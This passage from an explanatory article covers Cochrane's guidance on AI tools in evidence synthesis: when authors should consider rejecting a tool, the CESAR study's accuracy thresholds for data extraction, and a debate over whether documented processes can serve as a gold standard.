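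The organisations can't force developers to do this, but they can discourage authors from using tools that fall short. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise authors to consider rejecting a tool if nobody has published a relevant validation, if the only evidence comes from its developer, or if they cannot audit its output. Flemyng reports that some developers published missing information after Cochrane contacted them.

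The guidance doesn't set a general accuracy standard for tools because there is no consensus on one. Cochrane's CESAR study sets its own thresholds, though Flemyng's June 2026 list differs slightly from the figures given earlier. For data extraction, a tool must have an estimated sensitivity of at least 92%, with a confidence interval whose upper end reaches at least 97%. It must also make major errors in no more than 3% of cases, with a confidence interval that extends to 2% or lower. The human-only method in Gartlehner and colleagues' study made major errors in 2.7% of cases, which would meet the 3% limit, but it would fail the interval requirement because its interval of 2.4% to 3.1% doesn't extend to 2%.

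In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Lizheng Shi of Tulane University argues that a transparent, well-documented process can serve as the standard for these reviews, since people already tolerate some errors in human ones. Documentation makes errors easier to trace, but someone still has to look for them. A fully documented review could omit two opposing trials, and a reader would notice only by repeating the search or already knowing about the trials.
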